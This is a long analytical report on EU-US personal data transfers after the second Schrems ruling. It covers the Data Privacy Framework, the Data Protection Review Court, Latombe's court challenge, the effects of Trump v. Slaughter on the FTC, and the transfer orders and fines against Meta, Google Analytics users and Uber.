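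On remedies, the Commission had argued that a complaints body need not be a court. It cited a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, which accepts supervision by non-judges if they are independent and have effective powers. The Ombudsperson failed on both counts:

- **Independence.** The Secretary of State appointed the Ombudsperson, who reported to the Secretary and worked inside the State Department. The Commission's decision mentioned no special protection against dismissal.
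- **Power.** The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any violation the Ombudsperson found. The Court saw no sign that the Ombudsperson could issue decisions binding on them, and the promise gave complainants nothing they could enforce.

The Court then considered keeping Privacy Shield in force temporarily to avoid a legal vacuum, but declined. It reasoned that Article 49 of the GDPR already sets out when data may leave the EU without an adequacy decision or other safeguards, for example with a person's explicit consent or when a contract with them requires it. These exceptions cover somebody booking a hotel in Chicago, but they are much less useful to a company that sends its whole customer database to an American cloud provider every night, because European regulators read them narrowly. The European Data Protection Board told companies in 2020 that there was no grace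 period, although regulators had given them more than three months in 2015.

### What exporters had to check

The Court upheld the standard contractual clauses, and most companies fell back on them. But exporters now had to check the destination country's law case by case and add safeguards where it fell short. If American law required the recipient to do more than is necessary in a democratic society, obeying that law would breach the clauses. The Court also held that regulators' duty to stop transfers was not limited to exceptional cases.

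It was awkward to ask private companies to judge foreign surveillance law. The Court had just found Section 702 incompatible with EU standards in a case where the US government had defended it. A Portuguese software firm was now expected to ask its lawyer the same question about its American email provider, and possibly reach a more favorable conclusion than the Court had.

The European Data Protection Board published draft guidance in November 2020 and a final version in June 2021. The Board told exporters to map their transfers, identify the legal tool they were using, assess the destination's law and practice, and adopt "supplementary measures" where the tool alone was not enough. Exporters then had to complete any formal steps and repeat the assessment at intervals. The measures could be technical, contractual or organisational, but the Board warned that contracts and internal policies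 would generally not stop a government from accessing the data.

If a European company stores an encrypted backup in the United States and keeps the keys in Europe, the American provider has no readable data to hand over to the US government. Pseudonymising research data can offer similar protection, provided that only the European side can link it back to people. But many services, including social networks, payroll systems and most cloud software, have to read the data to work. The European Data Protection Board could not think of any effective technical measure for a cloud provider that needs readable data and is subject to excessive surveillance powers.

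Applied strictly, that would have ended a large share of transatlantic transfers. The Board softened the guidance before finalizing it. The draft had told exporters not to rely on how likely the authorities were to want their data. Under the final version, exporters could continue without extra measures if they had no reason to believe that the problematic law would apply in practice to their data, and could document why. An industrial supplier sending staff phone numbers to its Ohio office might be able to show this, but Facebook could not credibly do so because Section 702 applies directly to companies like it.

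The Commission's new standard clauses, adopted on 4 June 2021, took a similar approach. Both parties had to declare that they had no reason to believe local law would prevent the recipient from complying with the clauses, and they could take account of documented experience with past government requests. The recipient had to tell the exporter about such requests where the law allowed, and give the authorities as little data as possible. Secrecy rules often forbid this notice in intelligence cases, so it helps least against the kind of surveillance at issue in the second Schrems case. Companies had until 27 December 2022 to replace the old clauses in existing contracts.

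These rules produced a great deal of documentation, but how much protection they added depended on the transfer. Firms that could encrypt the data and keep the keys gained a real barrier to access. Many others only documented why they considered the risk small.

### Did the Court hold America to a double standard?

Many American critics thought the Court was holding the United States to a standard it could not impose on EU member states. The EU treaty leaves national security to each member state, and the GDPR does not govern their intelligence agencies. French law let the prime minister authorise surveillance of international communications without a judge's approval. Germany's constitutional court had ruled only in May 2020 that the German foreign intelligence service must respect constitutional privacy rights when it spies on foreigners abroad. In these critics' view, a European's data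 could be less well protected from a European agency than from the NSA, yet only the transfer to the United States was unlawful.

The legal reply is that the treaty's exception divides powers between the EU and its member states, which do not include the United States. The Commission had to certify that American protection matched EU law, and weak supervision in France does not affect whether it did.

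In October 2020, less than three months after the second Schrems judgment, the Court of Justice ruled on British, French and Belgian surveillance laws. It held that EU law applies when a state orders telecoms companies to keep or hand over data, even for national security. It rejected the British practice of requiring indiscriminate transfers to the security agencies, but allowed governments facing a serious threat to order general retention of traffic and location data for a limited time. Such orders must be subject to review by a court or independent body whose decisions are binding, a condition the Privacy Shield Ombudsperson would also have failed.

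This answers the charge fairly well for Section 702, which also works by compelling companies, but not for Executive Order 12333. When a European agency taps a cable itself, without ordering a company to help, EU law does not apply. The agency is bound by its national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the Strasbourg court accepted bulk interception in principle in May 2021, given sufficient safeguards. For that kind of spying, the Court did apply a standard to the United States that it cannot enforce against member states.

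The Irish judge had asked whether to measure American protection against EU law or the laws of the member states, and the Court chose EU law, namely the GDPR and the Charter. The United States therefore could not justify a new agreement by showing that its agencies were better supervised than France's, although that comparison has political force. It had to offer tighter limits on surveillance and a stronger remedy, and in 2022 it replaced the Ombudsperson with a review court.

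## The Data Privacy Framework and the challenges to it, 2022–2026

The Commission and the US government began negotiating a third agreement soon after the July 2020 judgment. On 25 March 2022, President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a deal in principle in Brussels without publishing a legal text. To carry out the American side of the deal, Biden signed Executive Order 14086 on signals intelligence (the collection of communications and other electronic signals) on 7 October 2022, and the Attorney General issued a regulation creating the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC). Both measures could be adopted quickly because neither needed a vote in Congress, but the lack of a vote was also critics' main argument against them.

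Companies noticed little difference, because self-certification and FTC enforcement continued as before. As Nash points out, the new commitments came from the US government.

### What Executive Order 14086 changed

The order covers all American signals intelligence, including collection under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333. Agencies may collect only what is necessary to advance a "validated intelligence priority". The collection must also be proportionate to that priority, taking into account the privacy of the people affected, whatever their nationality. Before the Director of National Intelligence submits priorities to the president for approval, the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, an official in the director's own office, must assess each one. The order prohibits collection for some purposes, such as suppressing dissent or giving American companies a competitive advantage.

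Unlike the American rules behind Privacy Shield, the order expressly requires necessity and proportionality. But American officials and judges decide what those terms mean, and they are not obliged to follow the EU court's strict reading.

The rules on bulk collection changed less. Agencies must prefer targeted collection and may collect in bulk only outside the United States, though this includes data in transit from Europe to the United States. The six permitted purposes are nearly identical to those in Obama's directive, PPD-28. The president can add purposes, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

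### How a complaint reaches the review court

A European who suspects unlawful surveillance complains to their national data protection authority. They have to identify the data, explain how it probably reached the United States and say what remedy they want, but they do not have to prove that an agency collected anything. The authority forwards the complaint to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who investigates whether the agencies broke American law and can order a binding remedy, such as deleting the data.

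The complainant then receives a standard reply that the investigation either found no violation or led to an order to fix one. The reply does not reveal which, or whether there was any surveillance. Either the complainant or an intelligence agency can ask the DPRC to review the decision.

Three judges hear the case. The complainant does not attend and cannot see the secret evidence. A special advocate with access to classified material makes sure the judges hear the complainant's side, but is not the complainant's lawyer. The judges can request more information and can replace the officer's decision with their own. Their ruling is final and binds the government. The complainant gets another standard reply. The Commerce Department must then check at least every five years whether the agencies have declassified the relevant records.

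The DPRC is part of the executive branch, not the judiciary. The Attorney General appoints at least six judges for renewable four-year terms. They must not have worked for the executive in the previous two years, and at least half must have been judges before. Only the Attorney General can remove them, and only for causes such as misconduct, neglect of duty or incapacity. The Ombudsperson under Privacy Shield had no such protection and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

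The remedy is open only to people from countries that the Attorney General has designated. To be designated, a country must allow commercial data transfers to the United States. If an EU court ended the framework, the Attorney General would have grounds to withdraw the remedy.

Hardly anyone has used the redress mechanism. Baker McKenzie's *Thought for the week*, written by a lawyer who had interviewed Schrems, counts two complaints in three years. Schrems blamed a requirement to show harm, but the lawyer replied that an email address or similar identifier was enough. The rules partly support both, because a complaint must allege a violation that adversely affected the person's privacy but need not include evidence of it. Another likely reason is that people gain so little from complaining. Even if a complaint succeeds, the person gets a letter that does not mention the success.

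### The adequacy decision and what it rests on

The Commission published a draft adequacy decision in December 2022. The European Parliament advised against adopting it in a non-binding opinion. The member states' representatives approved it on 6 July 2023 by 24 votes out of 27, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. The Commission adopted it on 10 July, in time to spare Meta from carrying out an Irish order to stop its transfers. The Commission's accompanying press release, *Data Protection* (2023), presented the American safeguards as an answer to all of the EU court's concerns.

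| Safeguard | Compared with Privacy Shield | Legal basis in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity and proportionality limits | New wording, which the DPRC can apply | Executive order |
| Permitted purposes for bulk collection | Almost unchanged | Executive order; the president can add to the list |
| Civil Liberties Protection Officer and DPRC | New, with binding decisions | Executive order and Attorney General's regulation |
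| Annual check on how complaints are handled | New task for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The board exists by statute; the task comes from the order |
| FTC enforcement against companies | Essentially unchanged since 2000 | Statute of 1914 |

Biden's successors can revoke the order with a signature, and the safeguards that are new in substance depend on it. Under US Supreme Court precedent, however, a regulation like the one that created the DPRC binds the executive while it is in force. A president who disliked a DPRC ruling could not lawfully ignore it and would have to change the rules openly.

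Nash thinks a president is unlikely to revoke the order without wanting to end the adequacy decision, because companies would have to go back to consent, standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules. American companies therefore have a strong interest in keeping the order, but that interest does not help Europeans if the president changes the order without formally revoking it or leaves its oversight bodies empty.

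### Latombe's case in the General Court

Latombe filed his annulment action on 6 September 2023. He also sits on the board of the French data protection authority, but he sued in a personal capacity (Lewis Silkin, *Transatlantic trouble*, 2025). He complained that online platforms he used sent his data to the United States. Ireland and the United States intervened to support the Commission. In October 2023 the court refused to suspend the framework while the case was pending, and on 3 September 2025 it dismissed the action.

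The Commission had argued that Latombe was not entitled to sue. In *Latombe / Kommission* (2025), the EU General Court left that question open because it considered his arguments unfounded anyway. At the hearing, he had withdrawn a complaint about language rules, leaving four pleas: the right to an independent tribunal, privacy and bulk collection, automated decisions, and data security.

Latombe argued that the DPRC was not an independent tribunal because it depended on the executive. It reviews the decisions of an official who works for the intelligence director, and the Attorney General chooses its judges after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is also part of the executive. The court replied that the official's independence did not matter, because the DPRC can reconsider each case in full. It found the board independent by design because its five members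 serve fixed terms and no more than three may come from one party. It also found that the DPRC's judges had protection against dismissal and interference.

Latombe's stronger point was that Article 47 of the Charter requires a tribunal "previously established by law", and no legislature had established the DPRC. The requirement is meant to prevent the executive from controlling how courts are organised. The court accepted that an executive act had created the DPRC but held that substance mattered more than form. Because the American system only has to be essentially equivalent, it was enough that the text creating the DPRC guaranteed its independence. The court added that the Court of Justice had accepted in 2020 that a body other than an ordinary court could provide the remedy, and that the DPRC had fixed the Ombudsperson's two defects.

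This is a reasonable answer to the 2020 judgment, but it leaves part of the Article 47 problem unsolved. Rules against dismissal protect judges from the person who appointed them, but they do not stop a president from abolishing the tribunal, which is one of the dangers that requiring legislation is meant to prevent.

Latombe's main objection was that agencies do not need anyone's permission before they collect data in bulk, a fact nobody disputed. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court found nothing in the 2020 judgment that required prior authorisation. The General Court concluded that the judgment required, at a minimum, judicial review afterwards, which the DPRC provided.

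The European Court of Human Rights had set a stricter rule in *Big Brother Watch* (2021), a case about British interception. It held that an independent authority should approve a bulk operation at the outset, when the agencies define its object and scope. The General Court agreed that the case was relevant but treated prior approval as one safeguard among several. It reasoned that the need for safeguards grows as agencies move from collecting data to searching and reading it, and that only the initial collection was at issue. The United States could therefore make up for the lack of prior approval with clear rules, other oversight and the DPRC.

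That is probably the weakest part of the judgment. The Strasbourg court had found the British system in breach partly because a minister, not an independent body, authorised the interception. Prior approval can only be given at the initial stage, so it is odd to treat it as less necessary there. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, finds the judgment less demanding than the two Schrems rulings. She notes that the judges relied on Strasbourg case law, which gives states some latitude, rather than on the Court of Justice's stricter rulings on surveillance in the EU.

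The General Court barely examined Section 702, the law at the centre of the 2020 judgment. Latombe had challenged bulk collection, and the court held that Section 702 authorises only targeted collection, so it dismissed the law as irrelevant in a single sentence. The court accepted the DPRC as a remedy for people whose data an agency collects under any power, but it did not decide whether the new limits on Section 702 are strict enough.

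The court also accepted the president's power to add purposes for bulk collection in secret. Additions must respond to new security needs, and the intelligence director normally publishes them. People can complain about collection for an unpublished purpose as they can about any other, though it is hard to see how they would know to do so.

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and are made by a computer alone. The adequacy decision contains no equivalent rule. The court found that the GDPR still covers most such decisions about Europeans, and that American laws on credit, housing and employment cover much of the rest. Latombe objected that the Commission relied on a 2018 study that predated the rapid growth of AI services. The judges answered that a 2019 review had confirmed the study and that he had not adequately explained why AI made it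 irrelevant. They rejected both this plea and his plea on data security.

### Why the judges looked only at 2023

The General Court followed the usual rule for annulment actions and reviewed the American system as it stood on 10 July 2023, when Joe Biden was president. By the time it ruled, Donald Trump had been back in office for more than seven months.

For most acts, it is fair to judge legality on the facts at the time of adoption, because an institution cannot take account of later events. An adequacy decision, however, keeps authorising transfers every day. In the first Schrems judgment, the Court of Justice told courts to consider what had happened since the Commission adopted the decision, and Allioui argues that the General Court departed from that standard.

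The General Court referred instead to the Commission's duty to monitor American law continuously and, if necessary, to suspend, amend or repeal the decision. The Commission, which negotiated the deal, is therefore responsible for reacting to changes in Washington. It had a similar duty under Privacy Shield, which it left in force until the Court of Justice struck it down.

Schrems called the case "a rather narrow challenge" in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. He expected a broader review of American law to turn out differently.

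### The appeal

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, in case C-703/25 P. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- The General Court misjudged the rules for appointing and dismissing DPRC judges.
- It was wrong to accept a tribunal that no legislature had established.
- It misread the case law of both European courts on prior authorisation for bulk collection.
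- It contradicted itself in accepting the president's power to add secret purposes.

He did not renew his arguments about automated decisions and security. The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026.

The Court of Justice could avoid a definitive answer in several ways. Nash notes that it might find that Latombe had no standing, a question the General Court left open, and therefore not consider his arguments. It hears appeals only on points of law, so it is not well placed to weigh new evidence about the Trump administration. A victory for the Commission would leave the later changes untested, unless the Court decided that its 2015 rule on subsequent events also applies to annulment actions.

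### What has changed in the United States

In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum. The Attorney General is supposed to consult the board before appointing DPRC judges, and the board is supposed to check every year whether the complaints system works and whether agencies obey its rulings. Nash thinks a board without a quorum probably cannot open new investigations. The board had lacked a quorum for about two months when the General Court held its hearing on 1 April 2025, but the court considered only the facts as of 2023, and it based its description of the board as independent and bipartisan on the board's founding statute.

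Ousted members challenged their removal. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) reports that they accuse Trump of violating the executive order meant to bind him, and that an appeals court paused the case to await the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC.

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and let agencies compel help from more companies, including other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. The Court of Justice had found the law too broad even before this expansion. Congress then postponed the expiry only until June 2026, when the provision lapsed. Executive Order 14086 still limits any collection that continues under existing court orders. If the administration replaced Section 702 with an executive order, both the surveillance power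 and the limits on it would come from the president.

The 1914 statute allowed a president to remove a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935. Trump dismissed the commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without citing any of those causes, and on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court upheld the dismissal and overruled the 1935 precedent. According to Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, the Court reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, so Congress cannot stop the president from removing its commissioners at will.

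The FTC keeps its legal powers. But in the adequacy decision, the European Commission described the FTC as an independent authority, citing its commissioners' protection against removal. That protection has ended, so a stated premise of the decision is no longer true.

### Whether the framework has lost its basis

The next day noyb, the Vienna privacy group that Schrems founded, sent the Commission a letter, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), and publicly called for an orderly withdrawal of the adequacy decision. noyb argues that because the EU treaties require an independent authority to supervise data protection, a foreign country must also have one to offer essentially equivalent protection. The United States offered the FTC, which noyb says the Commission mentioned 259 times in the adequacy decision, but the Supreme Court has now ruled that Congress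 cannot protect the FTC's independence.

In July, Anu Talus, the chair of the European Data Protection Board, asked the Commission to review the framework. She pointed to the passages on the FTC's independence and the old limits on removing its commissioners.

*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports how officials responded at a privacy conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, saw no practical impact because the FTC can and must still enforce companies' commitments. He added that few complaints reach the FTC, since the company, an independent dispute body and an arbitrator can all deal with them first. Louisa Klingvall, who heads the Commission's data flows unit, largely shared his confidence but described the Commission's assessment as ongoing. She stressed that the ruling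 concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data, and did not affect other transfer tools.

Greenstein is right about the FTC's powers, and no evidence has emerged that the ruling has changed how the agency handles European data. White's *After Slaughter* reports that Maneesha Mithal, who used to run the FTC's privacy division, told an audience in July that the agency had shown no sign of retreating from its commitments to enforce privacy, though she expected bigger swings between administrations.

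But under EU law, a body can lack independence even if nobody has interfered with it. Verfassungsblog cites a judgment against Germany in which the Court of Justice required data protection authorities to be free from government influence even when they supervise only private companies. In 2020 the Court likewise objected that nothing protected the Ombudsperson from dismissal, without asking whether anyone had threatened to dismiss one. The General Court's more lenient approach in Latombe's case does not help the FTC much. That court excused the DPRC's lack of a statutory basis because the texts that created it protected its judges. FTC commissioners no longer have such protection, even though the agency has a statutory basis.

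The Commission's best defence is that essential equivalence does not require identical institutions. Under the GDPR, the Commission must take account of independent supervisors when assessing a country, and it could argue that arbitration, state attorneys general and the courts make up for a less independent FTC. It would have to include that reasoning in a new or amended decision, because the current one relies on the old description of the FTC.

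Noyb's case against the DPRC is weaker. The group argues that *Slaughter* undermines all independent bodies in the American executive, including the review court. An article on Verfassungsblog disagrees because the Supreme Court ruled on limits that Congress imposes on a president, whereas the executive imposed the DPRC's safeguards on itself. A president could repair the damage to the FTC the same way, by issuing an order that protects the part of the agency responsible for European data. The article considers this legally possible but politically unlikely.

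Views also differ on standard contractual clauses. Klingvall and Mithal expect the clauses to survive because they rely on other oversight. According to noyb, companies using the clauses usually base their transfer impact assessments on the DPRC and the oversight board, and so must now reassess. This argument is fair for the board, though it would have been equally fair in January 2025. It is less convincing for the DPRC, whose legal position *Slaughter* did not directly change.

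None of this stops transfers for now, because the adequacy decision stays in force until the Commission repeals it or the Court of Justice strikes it down. More than 3,700 organisations were using the framework in November 2026. IAPP's *Schrems addresses emerging questions around EU-US Data Privacy Framework* reports that Schrems had earlier suggested he might not need to sue, because developments in the US could lead the Commission itself to pause the deal. The Commission has not done so, and Dvoretzky and colleagues think it is unlikely to. But they see at least a reasonable possibility that the Court will strike the decision down, and they advise companies to plan for that.

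After the ruling, noyb promised a lawsuit "in the coming weeks". Schrems said in August his team was drafting it, but he had not filed it by 19 November. The group expects such a case to take two to three years, so if it filed at the end of 2026, a judgment would come around 2029. By then, the framework would have lasted longer than Privacy Shield, even if the judgment went against it.

### A workaround or real convergence

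The privacy group noyb calls the Data Privacy Framework largely a copy of the two earlier agreements that the Court of Justice struck down, and considers the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC) a court in name only. The European Commission argues that the United States changed its rules to meet European objections.

The history of the remedy supports the Commission's position. Europeans had no remedy against surveillance under Safe Harbor and now have a panel that can overrule the intelligence agencies. The US government probably would not have given foreigners a binding remedy without pressure from the Court. The limits on surveillance also apply to people of every nationality, so the change reaches beyond the companies that joined the framework.

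There is much less evidence that the agencies have changed what they collect. The purposes for bulk collection are nearly the same as in 2014, Congress has widened Section 702, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether an agency has ever dropped an operation because it was disproportionate. There have been only two complaints in three years, so the DPRC has had little chance to show what it would do. The board that should have reported on all this lost its quorum in early 2025.

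American rules have moved closer to European ones, but compliance remains largely unverified and the new rules depend on the president's consent. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on his first day back in office but has so far left Executive Order 14086 in place, most likely because revoking it would deprive American companies of their easiest legal route to European data.

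## The transfer orders and fines against Meta and other companies

The two Schrems judgments struck down agreements but left it to regulators to order companies to stop sending data. On 12 May 2023, almost ten years after Schrems complained about Facebook, the Irish regulator ordered the company, by then called Meta, to suspend its transfers to the United States and fined it €1.2 billion, a record under the GDPR. Meta never had to carry out the suspension because the Data Privacy Framework took effect before it was due.

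### From the complaint to a draft order

The Data Protection Commission reopened Schrems's complaint after the 2015 judgment, and its final decision, *In the matter of Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2023), describes what followed. By May 2016 Helen Dixon, the commissioner, had reached much the same view she would adopt in 2023, that the standard contractual clauses could not make up for the weaknesses of American law. She took that question to the Irish High Court instead of deciding the complaint. The main hearing lasted 21 days and included five experts on US law. Facebook appealed against the High Court's findings and lost in the Irish Supreme Court in 2019. In July 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the clauses, which left Dixon to decide whether Facebook could rely on them.

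On 28 August 2020, only six weeks after the judgment, she sent Facebook a preliminary draft decision proposing to suspend the transfers. Facebook challenged the draft in the High Court on 10 September, and a judge halted the inquiry four days later. The inquiry resumed in May 2021, after Facebook lost the case.

Dixon had opened this inquiry on her own initiative, separately from Schrems's complaint, and Schrems also sued her. They settled in January 2021, with Dixon agreeing to investigate his complaint separately. The regulator was then running two inquiries into substantially the same issue, and its draft decision on the original complaint did not reach other regulators until April 2023.

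Meta mainly argued that American law and practice already provided the protection EU law required. It had added supplementary measures anyway, but Dixon found that none would protect users if the US government demanded their data under Section 702. Meta also could not rely on the GDPR's exceptions for particular situations, because its transfers were "systematic, bulk, repetitive and ongoing". In July 2022 Dixon sent the other European regulators a draft that would have suspended the transfers without a fine.

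### The dispute among regulators

When a company operates in several EU countries, the regulator where it has its main European establishment leads the case. The lead regulator must show its draft decision to the others. If one of them raises a reasoned objection that the lead regulator won't accept, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority.

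According to the Data Protection Commission (2023), 47 authorities, including Germany's many state regulators, could comment on the draft. None disputed that Meta had broken the law. But the Austrian, French, German and Spanish authorities wanted a fine, and the French and Germans also wanted an order covering data that Meta had sent to the United States since July 2020.

Dixon opposed both. She argued that stopping the transfers would remedy the violation and that a fine would add little deterrence. In her view, Meta had acted in good faith, using transfer tools that the law provided. She also thought a fine might discriminate against Meta, because regulators had found other companies' transfers unlawful without fining them.

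President Biden signed Executive Order 14086 during this dispute, and Meta asked Dixon to consider revising her draft. She declined because she had to apply the law as it stood. The US had not yet designated the EU as eligible for the new complaints system or appointed any judges to the review court, and the intelligence agencies had a year to update their procedures.

On 13 April 2023 the Board sided with the objectors. The EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023) required Dixon to fine Meta and order it to stop unlawfully processing the transferred data in the United States, including storing it. The Board found that Meta had acted "at least with the highest degree of negligence", but did not find full intent. It noted that Meta had assessed whether its safeguards mitigated the weaknesses of American law, when the 2020 judgment required them to compensate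 for those weaknesses.

The Board had the better argument about good faith. The infringement Dixon found began only on 16 July 2020, the day the Court ruled in a case about Facebook's own transfers. Meta could reasonably have misunderstood the law before that ruling, but it is hard to see how it could have missed the problem afterwards.

The maximum legal fine was 4% of worldwide turnover, or about $4.7 billion on Meta's 2022 revenue. The Board told Dixon to start her calculation between 20% and 100% of that amount. She arrived at a range of €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion and chose the lowest figure, a little over a quarter of the maximum.

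### The deadlines and the new agreement

Meta had about five months to suspend its transfers and six to deal with the data already in the United States. The suspension period allowed for the time limits on appeals, followed by twelve weeks for Meta and the regulator to agree on a plan.

| Date in 2023 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Dixon adopts the decision |
| 10 July | **The Commission adopts the Data Privacy Framework** |
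| About mid-August | Meta must submit its plan for the suspension |
| About mid-October | Meta must stop the transfers |
| About mid-November | Meta must stop unlawful storage and other processing in the US |

The framework therefore came three months before the suspension had to take effect, and about a month before Meta had to explain how it would comply. Dixon's decision had allowed for this. As quoted in Legal 500's *The EDPB Flexes Its Muscles*, it keeps the orders in force only until the underlying problem is resolved, and a new adequacy decision is one way to resolve it.

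Nothing in the decision suggests that Dixon chose the deadlines to suit the Commission, although the timing was convenient for everyone involved. She knew about the draft adequacy decision and refused to delay because of it. The appeal periods and planning time were enough to push the suspension into the autumn.

If the other regulators had accepted Dixon's original draft, the new framework would have removed the draft's only penalty. The fine punished past transfers, so it did not depend on whether later ones were lawful. The last two steps of the transfer cycle overlapped because data kept flowing under the standard clauses and the new agreement arrived before a regulator could interrupt the transfers.

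### Meta's warnings and its appeals

In its annual report of February 2022, Meta told investors that without a new agreement or another lawful way to transfer data, it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Days later, after wide press coverage, it insisted it was not threatening to leave. It made a similar argument to the Irish regulator, supporting it with a computer scientist's report on why Facebook needed the transfers. It also warned that deleting European users' data from its American data centres would delete all of their data, including the copies in Europe. Facebook had more than 255 million users in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area.

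Dixon replied that the difficulty came from the way Meta had built its systems. The Board added that a company must design its systems to comply with the law, especially after the Court had twice found American protection inadequate.

Meta's warnings that suspending transfers would devastate its business both raised and lowered the fine. The Board inferred from them that a considerable part of Meta's profit from serving Europeans came from breaking the law, which counted against the company. Dixon then reduced the fine because complying with the orders would be expensive.

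Meta did not withdraw Facebook. It had moved its transfers to the Commission's new standard clauses in August 2021 and kept transferring data. Because the suspension never took effect, nobody found out whether Meta would have shut down the service, redesigned it or asked the courts for more time. The regulator found the warnings credible enough to take the consequences of suspension seriously, but she still believed the transfers had to stop.

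Meta called the fine unjustified and promised to appeal, as ITPro's *Meta to fight “unjustified” record $1.3 billion GDPR fine* reported. It filed an annulment action on 13 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. The main obstacle was a December 2022 ruling in a case brought by Meta's subsidiary WhatsApp. The General Court had held that companies could not directly challenge the Board's binding decisions, because these were only a step towards the national regulator's final decision.

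In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling. It held that such a decision has legal effects of its own and directly concerned WhatsApp, and it sent the case back to the General Court to consider the merits. According to Newman (2026), in *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*, this also allowed Meta's challenge to proceed. Whether Meta could bring the case had by then gone unsettled for more than two and a half years. Meta still listed the fine and the orders among its legal risks in *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of its first-quarter report.

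### Google Analytics and the 101 complaints

In August 2020, a month after the second Schrems judgment, noyb filed 101 complaints against organisations across Europe whose websites sent visitors' data to Google or Facebook. Many concerned Google Analytics, a tool that shows website owners how people find and use their pages. Each complaint targeted a particular website as well as the American company, so the cases went to many national regulators and did not all depend on the Irish one.

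Austria's regulator ruled first, finding in a decision that became public in January 2022 that a health website had broken the GDPR by using Google Analytics. The French and Italian regulators reached similar conclusions later that year. Google had added safeguards, but these did not stop American agencies from obtaining data that Google could read.

Meta argued that the principle of equal treatment ruled out fining it alone, because the regulators had not fined the websites in the cases it cited. It also pointed to a decision about the European Parliament, in which the data protection supervisor for EU institutions had found a breach without imposing a fine.

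The Board answered that Meta had not shown the cases were alike and that regulators must judge each on its facts. This was legally weak, since the websites and Meta had broken the same rules for the same reason. A better answer was that a website using Google Analytics passes on identifiers and browsing records, whereas Facebook was sending its users' photos, contacts and private messages, and had already been through two court cases over those transfers.

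Sweden's regulator eventually issued fines on 3 July 2023 for using Google Analytics, charging the telecoms company Tele2 12 million kronor, about €1 million, and the online retailer CDON 300,000 kronor. A week later the Commission adopted the new framework, which gave websites a lawful way to use the tool once Google had joined.

### The fine on Uber

Uber's case concerned the period between Privacy Shield and the framework. A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the case passed to the Dutch regulator, which opened its investigation in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

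The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million on 22 July 2024, according to CNIL's *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024). Uber had sent drivers' data to its American headquarters from August 2021 to November 2023. Agence Europe's *Uber fined €290 million for illegally transferring personal data to United States* lists the data sent, which included location data, payment details, identity documents and, for some drivers, criminal and medical records.

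Uber's breach was simpler than Meta's. Meta used the standard clauses but failed to show that they protected anyone, while Uber did not use them at all during this period, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Dutch watchdog fines Uber €290 million*. The Dutch regulator so did not need to decide how much protection the clauses would have given.

Uber called the decision flawed. In a statement quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *Uber to appeal Dutch DPA fine of €290m on data transfers*, it said it had complied with the GDPR during three years of "immense uncertainty between the EU and US". Uber had some basis for saying this, because the Commission had written its 2021 clauses for recipients that the GDPR does not already cover. Uber's American parent was arguably covered because it helped decide how the company used drivers' data. But Uber could have looked for another legal basis, and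 the problem with the clauses only weakly justified transferring the data without one.

By the time of the fine, Uber had joined the Data Privacy Framework and its current transfers were lawful. The company appealed, and Privacy International, in *Dutch DPA fines Uber €290 million*, expected the appeal to take four years. In July 2026, *Uber fined €290M over EU driver-data transfers* (Gupta, 2024), an entry in an online directory of fines, still listed the case as under appeal.

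### Why enforcement took so long

Critics of the Irish regulator blame the system that gives one national authority the lead. Most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles most of the important cases, and other national regulators mostly have to wait for its draft decisions. The regulator also caused some of the delay in Schrems's case. It wrongly refused to investigate in 2013, and in 2016 it asked the courts about standard contractual clauses in general when Schrems wanted a decision about Facebook. Four years later the Court answered that regulators should examine each company's transfers, which sent the case back to Dublin.

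But the courts account for nearly seven of the ten years. Schrems's challenge to the 2013 refusal took two years, Dixon's case about the clauses took just over four, and Facebook's challenge to her draft took eight months. After the Court ruled in 2020, the Irish inquiry lasted less than three years, including the months it was on hold. The Dutch took more than three years over Uber, although the breach was more straightforward. Spreading the work among many regulators did not guarantee speed either. Austria decided its first Google Analytics case in about 16 months, but Sweden took almost three years.

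Another drawback of the lead system was that Dixon's decision could bind only Meta, although she wrote that any internet platform subject to the PRISM surveillance programme might be breaking the law in the same way. Since the Court had upheld the clauses, she could not order a general halt to transfers. Stopping Google or Microsoft would have required a separate inquiry, and probably separate litigation, for each.

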